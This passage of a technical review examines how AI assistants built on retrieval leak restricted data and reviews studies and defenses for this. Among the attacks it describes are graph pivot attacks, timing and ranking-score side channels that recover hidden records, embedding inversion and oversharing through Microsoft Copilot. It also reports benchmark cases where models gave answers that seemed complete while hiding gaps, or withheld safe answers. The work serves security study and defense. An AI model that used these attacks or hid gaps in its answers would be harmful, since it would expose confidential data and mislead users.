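In a separate test with artificial embeddings, the filter raised precision, the share of returned chunks that were relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. The gain probably came from returning shorter lists once the forbidden chunks were removed. Recall was 1.000 both before and after, and an index containing only the tenant's own chunks also had a precision of 0.200. A clearer benefit was that the right chunk always ranked first with the filter, which it had not done before.

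The drawback of post-filtering appeared when Arceo and Narsing enlarged the collection. They used sqlite-vec, a store without predicate pushdown, and fetched 25 candidates for every five results they wanted.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall for five results | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

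Arceo and Narsing attribute the fall in recall to other tenants' documents crowding out the user's own. A fall is plausible, but its size may be largely due to the test's design. All four recall values equal exactly 100 / N, where N is the number of chunks in the collection. The earlier arithmetic gives the same formula for a tenant who keeps 20 readable chunks while the collection grows, since 25 × (20 / N) / 5 = 100 / N. The test would also produce these values if it treated one chunk in 20 as relevant and always found five of them. In that case, the falling recall would be weak evidence of missed answers. A company whose tenants all grow at the same rate is unlikely to see its recall fall to 0.002.

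Arceo and Narsing note that the zero leakage rate depends on correct logins, reliable ownership labels and a store that applies its filters correctly. In an experiment with 192 documents, Liu and colleagues removed 12.5 percent of the permission labels and let the system treat unlabeled documents as open. The model then copied protected passages word for word in 9.4 to 12.5 percent of cases, although the filter worked as designed.

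### What counts as exposure

According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Namboothiri found that post-filtering, which fetches chunks first and checks permissions afterwards, exposed unauthorized context in 86.1 percent of base queries. Arceo and Narsing also filtered chunks after the search but measured zero exposure.

The two results appear to measure leaks at different stages. Arceo and Narsing counted a leak when a forbidden chunk remained after the permission checks. Namboothiri probably counted every query for which the search fetched a forbidden chunk, even if the checks then removed it. The same system could therefore score 86.1 percent on Namboothiri's measure and zero on Arceo and Narsing's.

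When a search ignores permissions, high exposure to forbidden chunks before filtering is almost unavoidable. If a user may read two thirds of all chunks and the search returns five, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent. For the analyst, who may read only 1 percent, it is practically certain. The 86.1 percent therefore reflects both how the system works and how much of the collection users may not read.

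Fetching a forbidden chunk and then discarding it is less serious than giving it to the model, but even if the filter has no bugs, the chunk may end up in a log or cache, or pass through a re-ranking model run by another company. Namboothiri calls this problem "semantic overfetch" and proposes a rule named Authorization-First Retrieval, which requires the system to determine what the user may read before it selects candidate chunks. Pre-filtering and separate indexes satisfy this rule, but post-filtering does not.

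Liu and colleagues cite Arceo and Narsing's finding of zero leakage as evidence for filtering inside the database. But Arceo and Narsing's main test used sqlite-vec, so the protection came from the check on the store and the filter on the results. The stronger reasons to filter earlier are better recall and fewer places where forbidden text can leak.

### Checking every hop in a graph

Some systems also keep a knowledge graph, which links chunks to the people, companies and projects they mention. After the vector index returns its chunks, these systems follow the links to find related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but it can also retrieve forbidden text that a filter on the vector search would have excluded.

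For instance, the analyst is allowed to read a page about the sales team that mentions the head of sales, whose name also appears in the pay document. The software moves one hop from the page to the name and a second hop from the name to the pay document, then adds that document to the context. The vector search worked correctly, since it returned a page she is allowed to read.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, compares this to the confused deputy, a classic security problem in which a program is led to use its legitimate access for someone who lacks it. Here, the program that follows the links can read the whole graph and does not apply the analyst's limits. The problem arises because names and other shared entities have no owner. A supplier's name may appear in every department's documents, so the software that builds the graph gives it no permission label.

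Thornton tested three collections. Vector search alone, with a permission filter, returned no forbidden items in any of them. Following links without a second check produced these results:

| Collection | Queries that fetched forbidden items | Forbidden items per query | Items in the context, before and after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents, 4 tenants | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 and 56 |
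| 50,000 Enron emails, 5 departments | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 and 25 |
| 887 sections of US annual reports, 4 industries | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 and 22 |

The synthetic figures come from 350 ordinary questions, with no planted documents. The rate varied with how many names the groups had in common, and the 95.4 percent reflects a collection that Thornton built with many shared names. The Enron result is more informative about real companies, although Thornton assigned the sensitivity labels by keyword. In all three collections, every leak first occurred exactly two hops from the starting chunk, because the graph connects one chunk to another through a shared name.

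The fix is to check permissions again on everything the links lead to. This reduced leakage to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. Zero leakage was expected, because the fix removes items using the same tenant and sensitivity test that the leakage measure uses to count them. The result shows that the check was in the right place, but not whether the labels are right. Leakage stayed at zero even when Thornton randomly changed up to 5 percent of the sensitivity labels, because the tenant labels were still correct.

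The check also removed harmless material. On the synthetic documents, the context shrank by 54 items, of which only about 16 were forbidden. Most of the others were probably names and other entities, which failed the check because they belong to no tenant. Thornton accepts this loss to keep the rule simple.

Thornton's software follows all the links and filters the results at the end. Thornton suggests that stopping at each forbidden item would be faster and equally safe. But under the same rule, the software would also stop at every unlabeled name and could miss permitted chunks beyond it. To filter while following links, a company would need to let the software pass through shared names and check every chunk it reaches through them.

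### Answers that leave something out

An assistant can give a misleading answer even when its permission filter works perfectly. Suppose the analyst asks whether the sales team will get raises next year. According to the handbook, managers propose raises every spring, but according to the pay document, the company has planned none for sales. An assistant limited to the handbook might tell her to expect a decision in the spring. That answer would be faithful to the handbook and reveal nothing confidential, but it would leave her thinking that raises for sales were still undecided.

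*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 tasks designed to measure this problem. They involve reviewing a business deal, auditing a company's compliance and responding to a security incident. Each task has six short synthetic documents, one of which contains the decisive information. In 58 tasks, the user isn't permitted to read that document. In one of those 58, the visible documents support going ahead with an acquisition, but a restricted memo describes an uninsured liability that should block it.

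Tallam's main measure applies only to the 58 incomplete tasks:

unsafe completeness rate = answers that seem complete and fail to report the gap correctly / incomplete tasks

Tallam designed two simple programs whose behavior marks the ends of the scale. One always answered from the visible documents and scored 100 percent, the worst possible result. The other reported every gap, withheld an answer where the rules required it, and scored zero.

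The language models did much better than the program that ignored gaps. On the business-deal tasks, Claude Haiku gave unsafe answers in six of the 21 incomplete cases (28.6 percent) and GPT-4o in one (4.8 percent). Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the small Llama 3.1 8B gave none. None of the five models gave an unsafe answer on the compliance tasks. On the security tasks, where Tallam tested only the Claude models, Haiku withheld some answers that it could safely have given.

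Avoiding a false impression of completeness was easier than explaining what was missing. Tallam scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by whether it identified the missing evidence and the conclusions affected. On the business-deal tasks, Opus scored 0.740 and Llama 0.350, although neither gave an unsafe answer. Tallam accessed the models through different software, so small differences between companies' models mean little. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are also far behind current models.

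The tasks may be easier than real use in one important respect. In the acquisition example, a visible document states that the review excludes restricted material, so a model can infer that something is missing. An ordinary permission filter gives no such clue. The analyst's assistant receives the handbook chunks with no sign that the pay document was left out. Better reasoning can't make up for this, so the retrieval software would have to include a notice that it removed something.

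That message can itself reveal confidential information. Tallam's ideal report identifies the missing evidence and the restricted area that holds it. In the acquisition example, the user would learn that a liability document exists, which may itself be confidential. Likewise, an assistant that told the analyst it had left out the plan for next year's raises would confirm that there is one. If every answer carried a standard notice that it covers only documents the user can open, the notice would reveal nothing about any particular document. But Tallam considers general disclaimers weak, because readers can't tell from them which conclusion to doubt or what to do about it. A more useful notice for the analyst might add that questions about next year's raises should go to payroll, as long as it appears whether or not a plan exists.

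## What a working filter can still reveal

A developer can word a notice about missing documents so that it reveals nothing about them. Search software is harder to control, because it can disclose facts about hidden documents without returning any of them. The time a search takes may depend on whether the pay document matched it. The words in hidden documents can affect the ranking scores of documents the analyst is allowed to read. Anyone with a copy of the index can also study the pay document's embeddings without going through the filter.

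The first two are side channels, which leak information through a by-product of the system's work. A logged-in user may be able to observe them. Stored embeddings are mainly a risk when someone such as a database administrator, a cloud provider or a thief with a backup obtains the data itself.

### Response time in PostgreSQL

Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, examined databases that use post-filtering. Their attacker is a legitimate user who can send queries they choose and who knows the column names and the rough range of values, but not the contents. The filter makes no mistakes, and the attacker can't get around it or read the disk. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the researchers published their code.

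Under PostgreSQL's row-level security, checking the access rule on every row first would be safest, but the database often couldn't use its indexes and would have to read the whole table. PostgreSQL therefore lets some simple comparisons, such as "equals" and "greater than", run before the rule. It considers them safe because they can't reveal a value through an error message. The total time is roughly

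time to find matching rows + time to check permissions on those rows

If no row matches the query, the permission check takes almost no time. If a hidden row matches, the database has to check it before discarding it, so the reply takes slightly longer. The user gets an empty result either way, but can infer from the delay that a hidden match exists.

Earlier researchers had used this delay to test one guessed value at a time. Espiritu and Cash showed that it can also reveal values the attacker has not guessed. They built a hospital database with a million patient records, in which each doctor could see only the patients of one clinic. From a doctor's account, they recovered 99.99 percent of the Social Security numbers in about two and a half hours, using 40 million queries. In another test, they started with the separate values in each column and matched them into 100,000 complete records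 in a little over an hour.

The attack's accuracy depended heavily on the design of the access rule. When the rule had to look up the doctor's clinic in another table, a single measurement was right essentially every time on a quiet server and 96 percent of the time on a very busy one. With a faster rule, which read the clinic from the doctor's session, accuracy fell to 73 percent on a quiet server and almost to chance on a busy one. Placing the attacker about 3,000 kilometers away gave little protection. Disk encryption made no difference, because the database decrypts the data before searching it. However, the whole database fitted in memory, and a larger one would produce less regular timings.

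Espiritu and Cash closed the channel in their test by sorting each index by clinic first and rewriting the rule so that PostgreSQL could use that order. The database then searched only the doctor's own clinic, and the attack did no better than guessing. Neither change worked alone. The fix suits a rule that assigns each row to one clinic or customer, but many access rules are more complicated. The fix also requires a new index for every searchable column and slows searches by staff allowed to search all clinics.

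### Ranking scores and hidden words

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text-search systems, offer document-level security, which hides whole documents from users who may not read them. Both systems rank keyword matches with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word t is

log(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain t. Both counts include hidden documents.

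Suppose the analyst can see one chunk that contains the word "severance". If no other chunk among the 50,000 contains it, the word's weight is about 10.4. If all 40 chunks of the pay document contain it too, the weight falls to about 7.1. The score of the analyst's chunk therefore depends on text she can't read.

Researchers had already used this dependence to test whether a particular word appeared in hidden documents. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete scores also depend on which hidden words begin with the letters typed. An attacker who can see scores and add documents can use this to recover hidden words without guessing them in full.

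The researchers tested collections of up to 1,000 Enron emails and recovered the indexed words and phrases without error. The largest collection took about six hours. Some indexes also store phrases of up to four words to speed up autocomplete, and the researchers could use these to piece together long passages. The text recovered from a set of ten emails kept its general meaning and included a login name and password. Conditions were favorable because nobody else was changing the collection and it was stored in a single undivided index.

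The direct remedy is to calculate scores and complete words using only documents the user may read. A separate index for each user would achieve this, but it would require much more storage and maintenance, and small collections give poorer statistics on which words are rare. For autocomplete, the software could leave word rarity out of the score. Espiritu and Cash believe this would not noticeably affect many applications, because rarity doesn't change the order of results for a single autocomplete query.

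The researchers reported their findings to PostgreSQL, Elastic and OpenSearch in January 2026. All three acknowledged the report, and Elastic said it considered the problem a low priority.

### What reaches the user of an assistant

The analyst types a question instead of writing a database query, and the assistant answers in prose without scores. Cosine similarity compares the question with one chunk at a time, so other people's documents don't affect a chunk's score. But many assistants combine it with keyword search, and hidden documents can then influence the ranking even if the user never sees a score.

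Timing would be very hard to use through such an assistant. In the hospital test, a query took about 0.2 milliseconds on average, while the model in Arceo and Narsing's tests needed three to seven seconds to answer. Normal variation in the model's response time would hide a delay of well under a millisecond. Asking 40 million questions at three seconds per answer would also take almost four years, although a single record requires far fewer.

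Espiritu and Cash did not test this situation, and they leave open whether anyone could reconstruct data through an application that offers only a fixed set of query types. The risk is greater if the assistant can run database queries that the user dictates, or if the same index also supports a search page that displays scores. An intruder who takes over the application could use its database login and would then have nearly the access that Espiritu and Cash assume. An intermediary does not always provide enough protection, since researchers had earlier used the scoring channel on GitHub, whose search interface passed users' queries to Elasticsearch.

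### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a collection contains a particular document. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from extraction, which recovers content the attacker doesn't already have. A successful test establishes only that the document is there, but that can be harmful. If a clinic keeps an index of HIV patients' letters, the presence of someone's letter reveals that person's diagnosis.

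An attacker can sometimes tell from answers alone whether a system holds a particular document. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that a system may disclose a document's presence even if it never quotes the text, because its answers depend on what it retrieves. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents a method that needs only five questions.

A working permission filter should block this route to the pay document, since no part of the document reaches the model when the analyst asks a question. The risk remains in services where customers may search the entire collection but the operator wants to keep its sources secret. Liu and colleagues cite a defense for such cases that adds some randomness when building the document store. It reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2 to 53.6 percent and lowered task accuracy by 2.6 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent if the test used equal numbers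 of present and absent documents.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Embedding inversion aims to recover the text itself from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, in which one model guesses the text and a second repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the stored one. The attacker needs the stored embeddings and usually also needs to know which model produced them and have access to it. In the best case, Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly. Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need the same protection as the original text.

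Results vary widely with the length and type of text:

| Text | Embedding model from OpenAI | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages of about 32 tokens | text-embedding-ada-002 | 60.9% |
| Web passages of about 81 tokens | text-embedding-ada-002 | 8.0% |
| Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
| General instructions, 60–80 characters | text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% |
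| Wikipedia passages, 60–80 characters | text-embedding-3-small | 14.4% |
| Computer code, 60–80 characters | text-embedding-3-small | 9.8% |

The first two rows come from Morris and colleagues. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, obtained almost the same result for the longer passages but couldn't repeat the test on the shorter ones, because the original inversion model for that length was not public. They also recovered 36 percent of weak passwords and 4 percent of strong ones.

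The other rows are from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), in which Elaasar and Lopes ignored capitalization. Training the two inversion models for text-embedding-3-small took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined attacker could manage. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many followed stock phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the models recovered names or numbers, which would matter more than exact wording in a pay document.

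Chunks of company documents are often several hundred tokens long, so an attacker would rarely recover one verbatim. The general subject is probably easier to recover. *Rep2Text* (2025) found that a single vector lost most of the wording of a 256-token text but kept its broad topic, although that vector came from inside a language model rather than from a search index.

### Deleted documents that stay in the index

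Deleting a document may not delete its embeddings. Removing an embedding from an HNSW graph can break the paths that searches use to reach other embeddings, so many vector databases mark it as deleted and leave it in the index file.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, an open-source vector database. Ordinary requests for these records returned nothing, but the index file still contained all 500 embeddings. The HNSW index in FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. The files of a third product, Weaviate, grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained, but the researchers could not extract them.

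They then applied Vec2Text to deleted Wikipedia biographies and recovered 25.5 percent of people's names and 46.4 percent of places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses or details shared with other records. As a stricter test, they chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of them.

Rebuilding the index removes deleted embeddings from the current file but not from earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings at deletion and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and reduced recovery to zero. It works only if no copy of the key survives, and they found that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database could leave it recoverable. Like a rebuild, their method also seems to leave readable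 embeddings in older, unencrypted backups, because a search index needs them readable until the moment of deletion.

Deleted embeddings also slow the search slightly, because it still passes through them. Removing them completely reduced the average search time from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that someone with direct access to the search interface could use this difference to tell whether deleted embeddings had actually been removed. The difference is much too small to detect through an assistant.

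### Defenses and weak attackers

Only seven of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey measured whether an attacker could reconstruct source material from storage or other internal data. One of them used encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings, so that search still works. This lowered the BLEU score of the reconstruction attack Vec2Text from 83 to 12, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the original wording. Another defense hid a search's path through the graph from the server running it. This cut the share of graph links the server could reconstruct from 18.3 to 6.8 percent, with some loss of recall. The two results aren't directly comparable because one measures recovered wording and the other measures recovered links.

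Liu and colleagues also warn that a weak attack can make a defense look strong. When Chakraborttii and colleagues tried an unmodified Vec2Text on real intensive-care notes, it scored only 0.009 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, before they applied any defense. A score near zero with a defense in place would therefore have been little evidence that the defense worked. After they trained the inversion model on medical text and improved its search for likely wordings, the score rose to 0.232 on the records they had set aside for scoring.

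The same problem may explain conflicting results on quantization, which stores each number in an embedding less precisely. Seputis and Langerak found that 8-bit quantization reduced BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection without affecting search quality. In *Ghost Vectors*, 8-bit embeddings kept 93 percent of the original reconstruction quality, although that quality was low to begin with. Neither team retrained its inversion model on quantized embeddings, as a serious attacker might. Relying on quantization for protection would be unwise until someone has tested it against a retrained model.

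Adding random noise more clearly degrades search. In the lightest setting that Chakraborttii and colleagues tried, noise reduced ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.083, but the search found only 56 percent of the right results. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), this has no effect in practice, because an attacker can rescale the embeddings to a standard length.

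### Secret transformations for each policy

Some researchers have tried to build permissions into embeddings, an approach called geometric access control. Each access policy has its own secret transformation, such as a rotation. A trusted server applies it to the embeddings of documents under that policy and of questions from users who may read them. The vector database stores only the transformed embeddings.

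A rotation R changes the direction of every embedding but preserves the angles between them. For a question q and a document e under the same policy,

(Rq) · (Re) = q · e

so the ranking stays the same. Under different policies, the server rotates the question and the document differently, and their similarity usually falls close to zero. Some designs also attach a marker of length M to each embedding, with markers for different policies at right angles. Before the final rescaling, the similarity is at least M² − 1 within a policy and at most 1 across policies. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one.

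*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published methods and a combination of two of them on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. An unprotected search returned at least one forbidden document for every query, while none of the protected versions returned any.

The transformations were much harder to keep secret. Nouyep and colleagues assumed that a user had colluded with the database provider to obtain pairs of original and transformed embeddings. They counted how many pairs the user needed to reproduce at least 80 percent of the correct top-ten results, first with recovered document embeddings and then with a forged query for a forbidden policy.

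| Method | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge a query |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (secret rotation with noise) | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Shared rotation with a marker for each policy | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Encryption that preserves distance comparisons | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Trans-RAG combined with markers | 200–400 | 500–1,800 |

The ranges cover three embedding models. For methods with a secret transformation for each policy, forgery became harder as embeddings grew longer, but recovery did not become harder. The shared rotation was weaker because a user can learn it from documents they are allowed to read and then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy. Forging a query also requires a way to send it to the database without going through the trusted server.

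These are demanding assumptions, and Nouyep and colleagues know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested. A third weakness requires neither pairs nor keys. The database provider could sort the stored embeddings into their policy groups almost perfectly, because each transformation gives its group a recognizable position. The provider could see which embeddings belong together and how many there are, but would not learn what the payroll documents contain. Without the transformations, the same sorting method did no better than chance.

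Nouyep and colleagues suggest having the trusted server authenticate every query and changing the keys regularly, but they have not tested either measure. An ordinary filter applied before ranking matched the transformations' recall of 0.44. For a company that trusts its database provider, the transformations therefore offer little beyond a simple permission check.

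## Excessive permissions and failed confidentiality labels

A permission filter enforces whatever permissions are on record, including mistaken ones. Suppose a payroll officer saves a copy of the pay document to a project site so that a colleague can check some figures, without noticing that the whole company can open the site. The copy inherits the site's permissions, so the sales analyst is now allowed to read it. When she asks how the company decides on raises, the filter correctly lets the copy through, and the assistant tells her that the company has planned none for sales.

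Oversharing occurs when technically valid permissions give people access nobody intended. Microsoft describes it as one of the most common risks for organizations that deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for workplace files, email and chat. More than 30 million people had paid Copilot licenses by mid-2026, according to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

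### What Copilot lets a user see

Copilot fetches files, emails, chats and calendar entries through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. It runs each request with the signed-in user's permissions, and Microsoft states that it surfaces only data the user has at least permission to view. This restriction is weak because it treats a file the user has never heard of the same as one they open every day.

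Many employees can view far more than anyone intended. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) lists three sources of excess access: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Adding the built-in group "Everyone except external users" to a site opens it to the whole company in one step. Group access tends to build up more slowly. In *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, Schafer (2026) notes that access for a project may outlast the project, while the people responsible for its files move to other jobs.

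Microsoft has used a similar case to warn its customers. An employee asks Copilot about the company's structure, and Copilot follows its permission rule but still includes confidential details of a coming reorganization in its answer.

### Search effort as an informal barrier

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argues that assistants remove a protection that companies relied on but never documented. He told John that permission systems rested on an assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". AI agents don't get tired or frustrated, so they find excess permissions that a person would have given up looking for.

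Suppose the analyst can open 20,000 files, and the misplaced pay document is one of them. If she opened one file a minute in random order, she would need about 167 hours on average to reach it. SharePoint's keyword search could shorten that, but she would have to think of the right words. With an assistant that searches by meaning, she only has to ask an ordinary question about raises. She doesn't have to be curious about other people's pay, and that may be a bigger change than the speed Bargury emphasizes.

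Bargury says that Zenity has seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had it. John's article gives no count or details, and Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents. But Redmond, who writes a long-running guide to Microsoft 365, gives a similar account of the period before Copilot, when permissions were unmanaged and security depended largely on information being hard to find.

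Others reply that the assistant only revealed an existing fault. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* treats the problem as one of permissions, ownership and old data. Simon Azzopardi, chief executive of CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, also says the risk was always there. On this view, the payroll officer exposed the pay document by copying it, and any employee could have opened it from then on.

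The two arguments concern different parts of the same risk:

P(exposure) = P(permissions too broad) × P(an unintended reader finds the file | permissions too broad)

The reply is right that the assistant does not change the first factor. Bargury's argument is about the second, which can rise from almost zero to near certainty when someone asks a question on the right subject. A company whose permissions were always wrong can therefore face a much larger risk after it installs an assistant.

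If the permissions are at fault, the company has to fix them, and its IT department can't do that alone. An administrator can see that 4,000 people have access to a site, but often only the site's owner knows how many of them need it. Correcting the permissions also protects the file from ordinary browsing, keyword search and stolen accounts. If the assistant has removed a barrier, its supplier shares the responsibility and should let customers start with a few sites and add others after review. Petri, whose advice draws on both views, argues that staff can't repair a large, old system by hand and recommends that IT departments start by keeping Copilot away from the obvious high-risk areas.

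Surveys suggest that many companies have installed AI assistants before thoroughly reviewing permissions, although the surveys' sponsors sell products for managing Microsoft 365. In a Syskit survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK, reported by Schafer, 76 percent said their organizations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 percent said theirs had completed a thorough review of permissions first. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two thirds of organizations in CoreView's survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns about confidential data. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since Syskit counted pilots and tools other than Copilot, and a company that delayed Copilot may have installed it later.

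### Microsoft's remedies

Microsoft's published plan for rolling out Copilot has three phases, called Pilot, Deploy and Operate. In the optional pilot, a company gives Copilot to some of its users, and Microsoft suggests limiting Copilot to at most 100 popular, low-risk sites. The company can then look for overshared content before it extends Copilot to everyone, and repeat the checks once Copilot is in regular use.

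Several of the tools in Microsoft's guidance change only what Copilot can find, so the analyst could still open the misplaced pay document herself.

| Control | What it does | Can the analyst still open the file in SharePoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Temporarily limits Copilot's search to a list of chosen sites | Yes |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a chosen site from Copilot and company-wide search | Yes |
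| Data access governance reports | Identify sites that may be overshared | Yes, until someone corrects the permissions |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to named groups, even if old links or permissions remain | No, unless she belongs to one of the groups |

Restricted Content Discovery makes a site's files somewhat harder to find again while the company repairs its permissions. Collab365's *Microsoft ties SharePoint cleanup tools to Copilot and agent readiness* describes it as a temporary measure that works only on whole sites and can take more than a week to apply fully to a site with over 500,000 items. Until late July 2026, Copilot could still show users files on a hidden site that they had recently viewed, edited or shared. Microsoft then closed that gap and removed Copilot's buttons and menus from hidden sites (Microsoft, 2026).

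These errors have become easier to find. Since August 2026, Microsoft has offered a report that lists the individual files exposed through company-wide groups. Previously, administrators could see only the sites that contained them. In November, it made generally available an AI agent that administrators can ask in plain language for a prioritized list of overshared sites. Someone still has to decide which of those sites the company meant to share.

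### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

A company may want to keep some documents out of Copilot's answers even when the user has permission to read them. It can mark them with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and attach restrictions to the labels. Copilot applies these restrictions in addition to the permission check.

A label can encrypt a document and give each reader specific usage rights. Copilot can use the document for a reader only if they have the EXTRACT right, which also lets them copy text. According to Microsoft, Copilot won't summarize the document for a reader who has only the right to view it. The person who applied the encryption always keeps EXTRACT, so Copilot can still use the document when answering them.

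Data loss prevention (DLP) rules don't require encryption. An administrator specifies a condition and an action. For example, if a file is labeled "Highly Confidential", Copilot must not process its content. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* points out that without such rules, Copilot can process every document the user can access, whatever its classification. An intruder who takes over an employee's account could then use Copilot to search for the company's most sensitive files.

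DLP rules stop Copilot from summarizing a blocked item, but Microsoft says the item can still appear among the answer's citations. If the misplaced pay document has the right label, Copilot will leave its figures out of the answer but may give the analyst a link to it. She still has permission to view the file, so she can click the link and read everything. If the file had a name such as "No raises for sales 2027", she would learn the main point without opening it. The rule also blocks summaries for any payroll officers it covers, although the document is meant for them.

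Labels protect only the items that have them. A label on a SharePoint site does not pass to the files inside it, so if a payroll site is labeled "Confidential", a rule for confidential files still does not cover an unlabeled spreadsheet stored there. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control for unlabeled sensitive files and emails. It would apply to Cowork, one of Microsoft's AI assistants, and Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

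DLP rules for Copilot apply to emails sent since the start of 2025 but not to calendar invitations, and a changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. DLP does not scan files that users upload with a question. The rules originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension in 2026 to labeled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including a user's own computer.

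### The labeling error of February 2026

Even a correctly labeled email under a correct DLP rule can reach Copilot if the software fails to apply the rule. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarized emails that such rules should have excluded. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service notice CW1226324, in which Microsoft attributed the error to a "code issue". The error let Copilot Chat pick up confidential emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders but did not appear to affect other folders.

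Microsoft told The Stack that the error meant Copilot Chat could return content from labeled emails the user had written, but that it gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The permission check had worked, but the rule meant to keep labeled text away from Copilot had not. This is much less serious than a leak between colleagues, but it broke a promise that companies had relied on. A user could also have pasted a summary into a document with a wider audience, although Microsoft reported no such case.

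Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft issued its notice on February 3. The Stack, which saw a log of the alerts, reports that Microsoft had identified the cause and begun deploying a fix within three hours of first logging the problem. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected customers by February 20, and Microsoft later said it had updated the configuration for enterprise customers worldwide. Microsoft did not disclose how many organizations or emails were involved. It is unclear whether the fault began on January 21 or customers only noticed it then.

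The affected companies' settings were correct, so checking them gave little chance of spotting the error. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros learned only from a reader's comment on its website that its own organization was affected. After the fix, it tested the rule by sending a confidential email about an invented project, then asking Copilot Chat about it. Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. A company could repeat this test regularly with a labeled item in each mail folder and file store. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers Sent Items an obvious folder that Microsoft should have tested.

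The permission check can fail in a similar way. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a company AI platform that was supposed to limit each session to one workspace. When the software failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently continued with wider access, and users' requests reached material outside their intended limits without any attacker being involved. The engineers changed the software to refuse the request whenever the connection failed.

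### Restricted facts from permitted documents

An assistant can also reveal a restricted fact when every permission and label is correct. Suppose the company has removed the misplaced copy, and the analyst can no longer read any version of the pay document. She may still read three ordinary planning documents:

- this year's sales budget, with $1.2 million for salaries
- next year's sales budget, also with $1.2 million for salaries
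- the hiring plan, in which the same 15 people remain in the team all year

None of these documents mentions raises. An average raise of 3 percent would add $36,000 to next year's budget, so the three together strongly suggest that the company has planned no raises. This isn't certain, because the company might keep money for raises in a central fund. But an assistant that retrieved all three documents could give the analyst the main conclusion of a document she isn't allowed to read.

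Tallam calls this aggregation inference. If a user may read documents d₁ to dⱼ, and the model combines them into a result

r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ)

permission to read each document does not settle whether the user may have r. A permission filter can't answer that question, because it checks each document separately. Sensitivity labels have the same limitation. When Copilot creates a document from labeled sources, the new document can inherit the highest-priority label among them, but three sources labeled "General" would still produce a "General" document.

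The problem is older than AI. People who handle classified information call it the mosaic effect, and designers of statistical databases have long had to prevent users from combining harmless totals to work out one person's data. Tallam argues that AI agents make the problem harder to control because they may choose their sources as they go, and nobody has a formal description of how the model combines them. The user may not know which documents contributed. As with oversharing, an assistant also removes the effort of finding the pieces, and that effort may have kept many people from putting them together.

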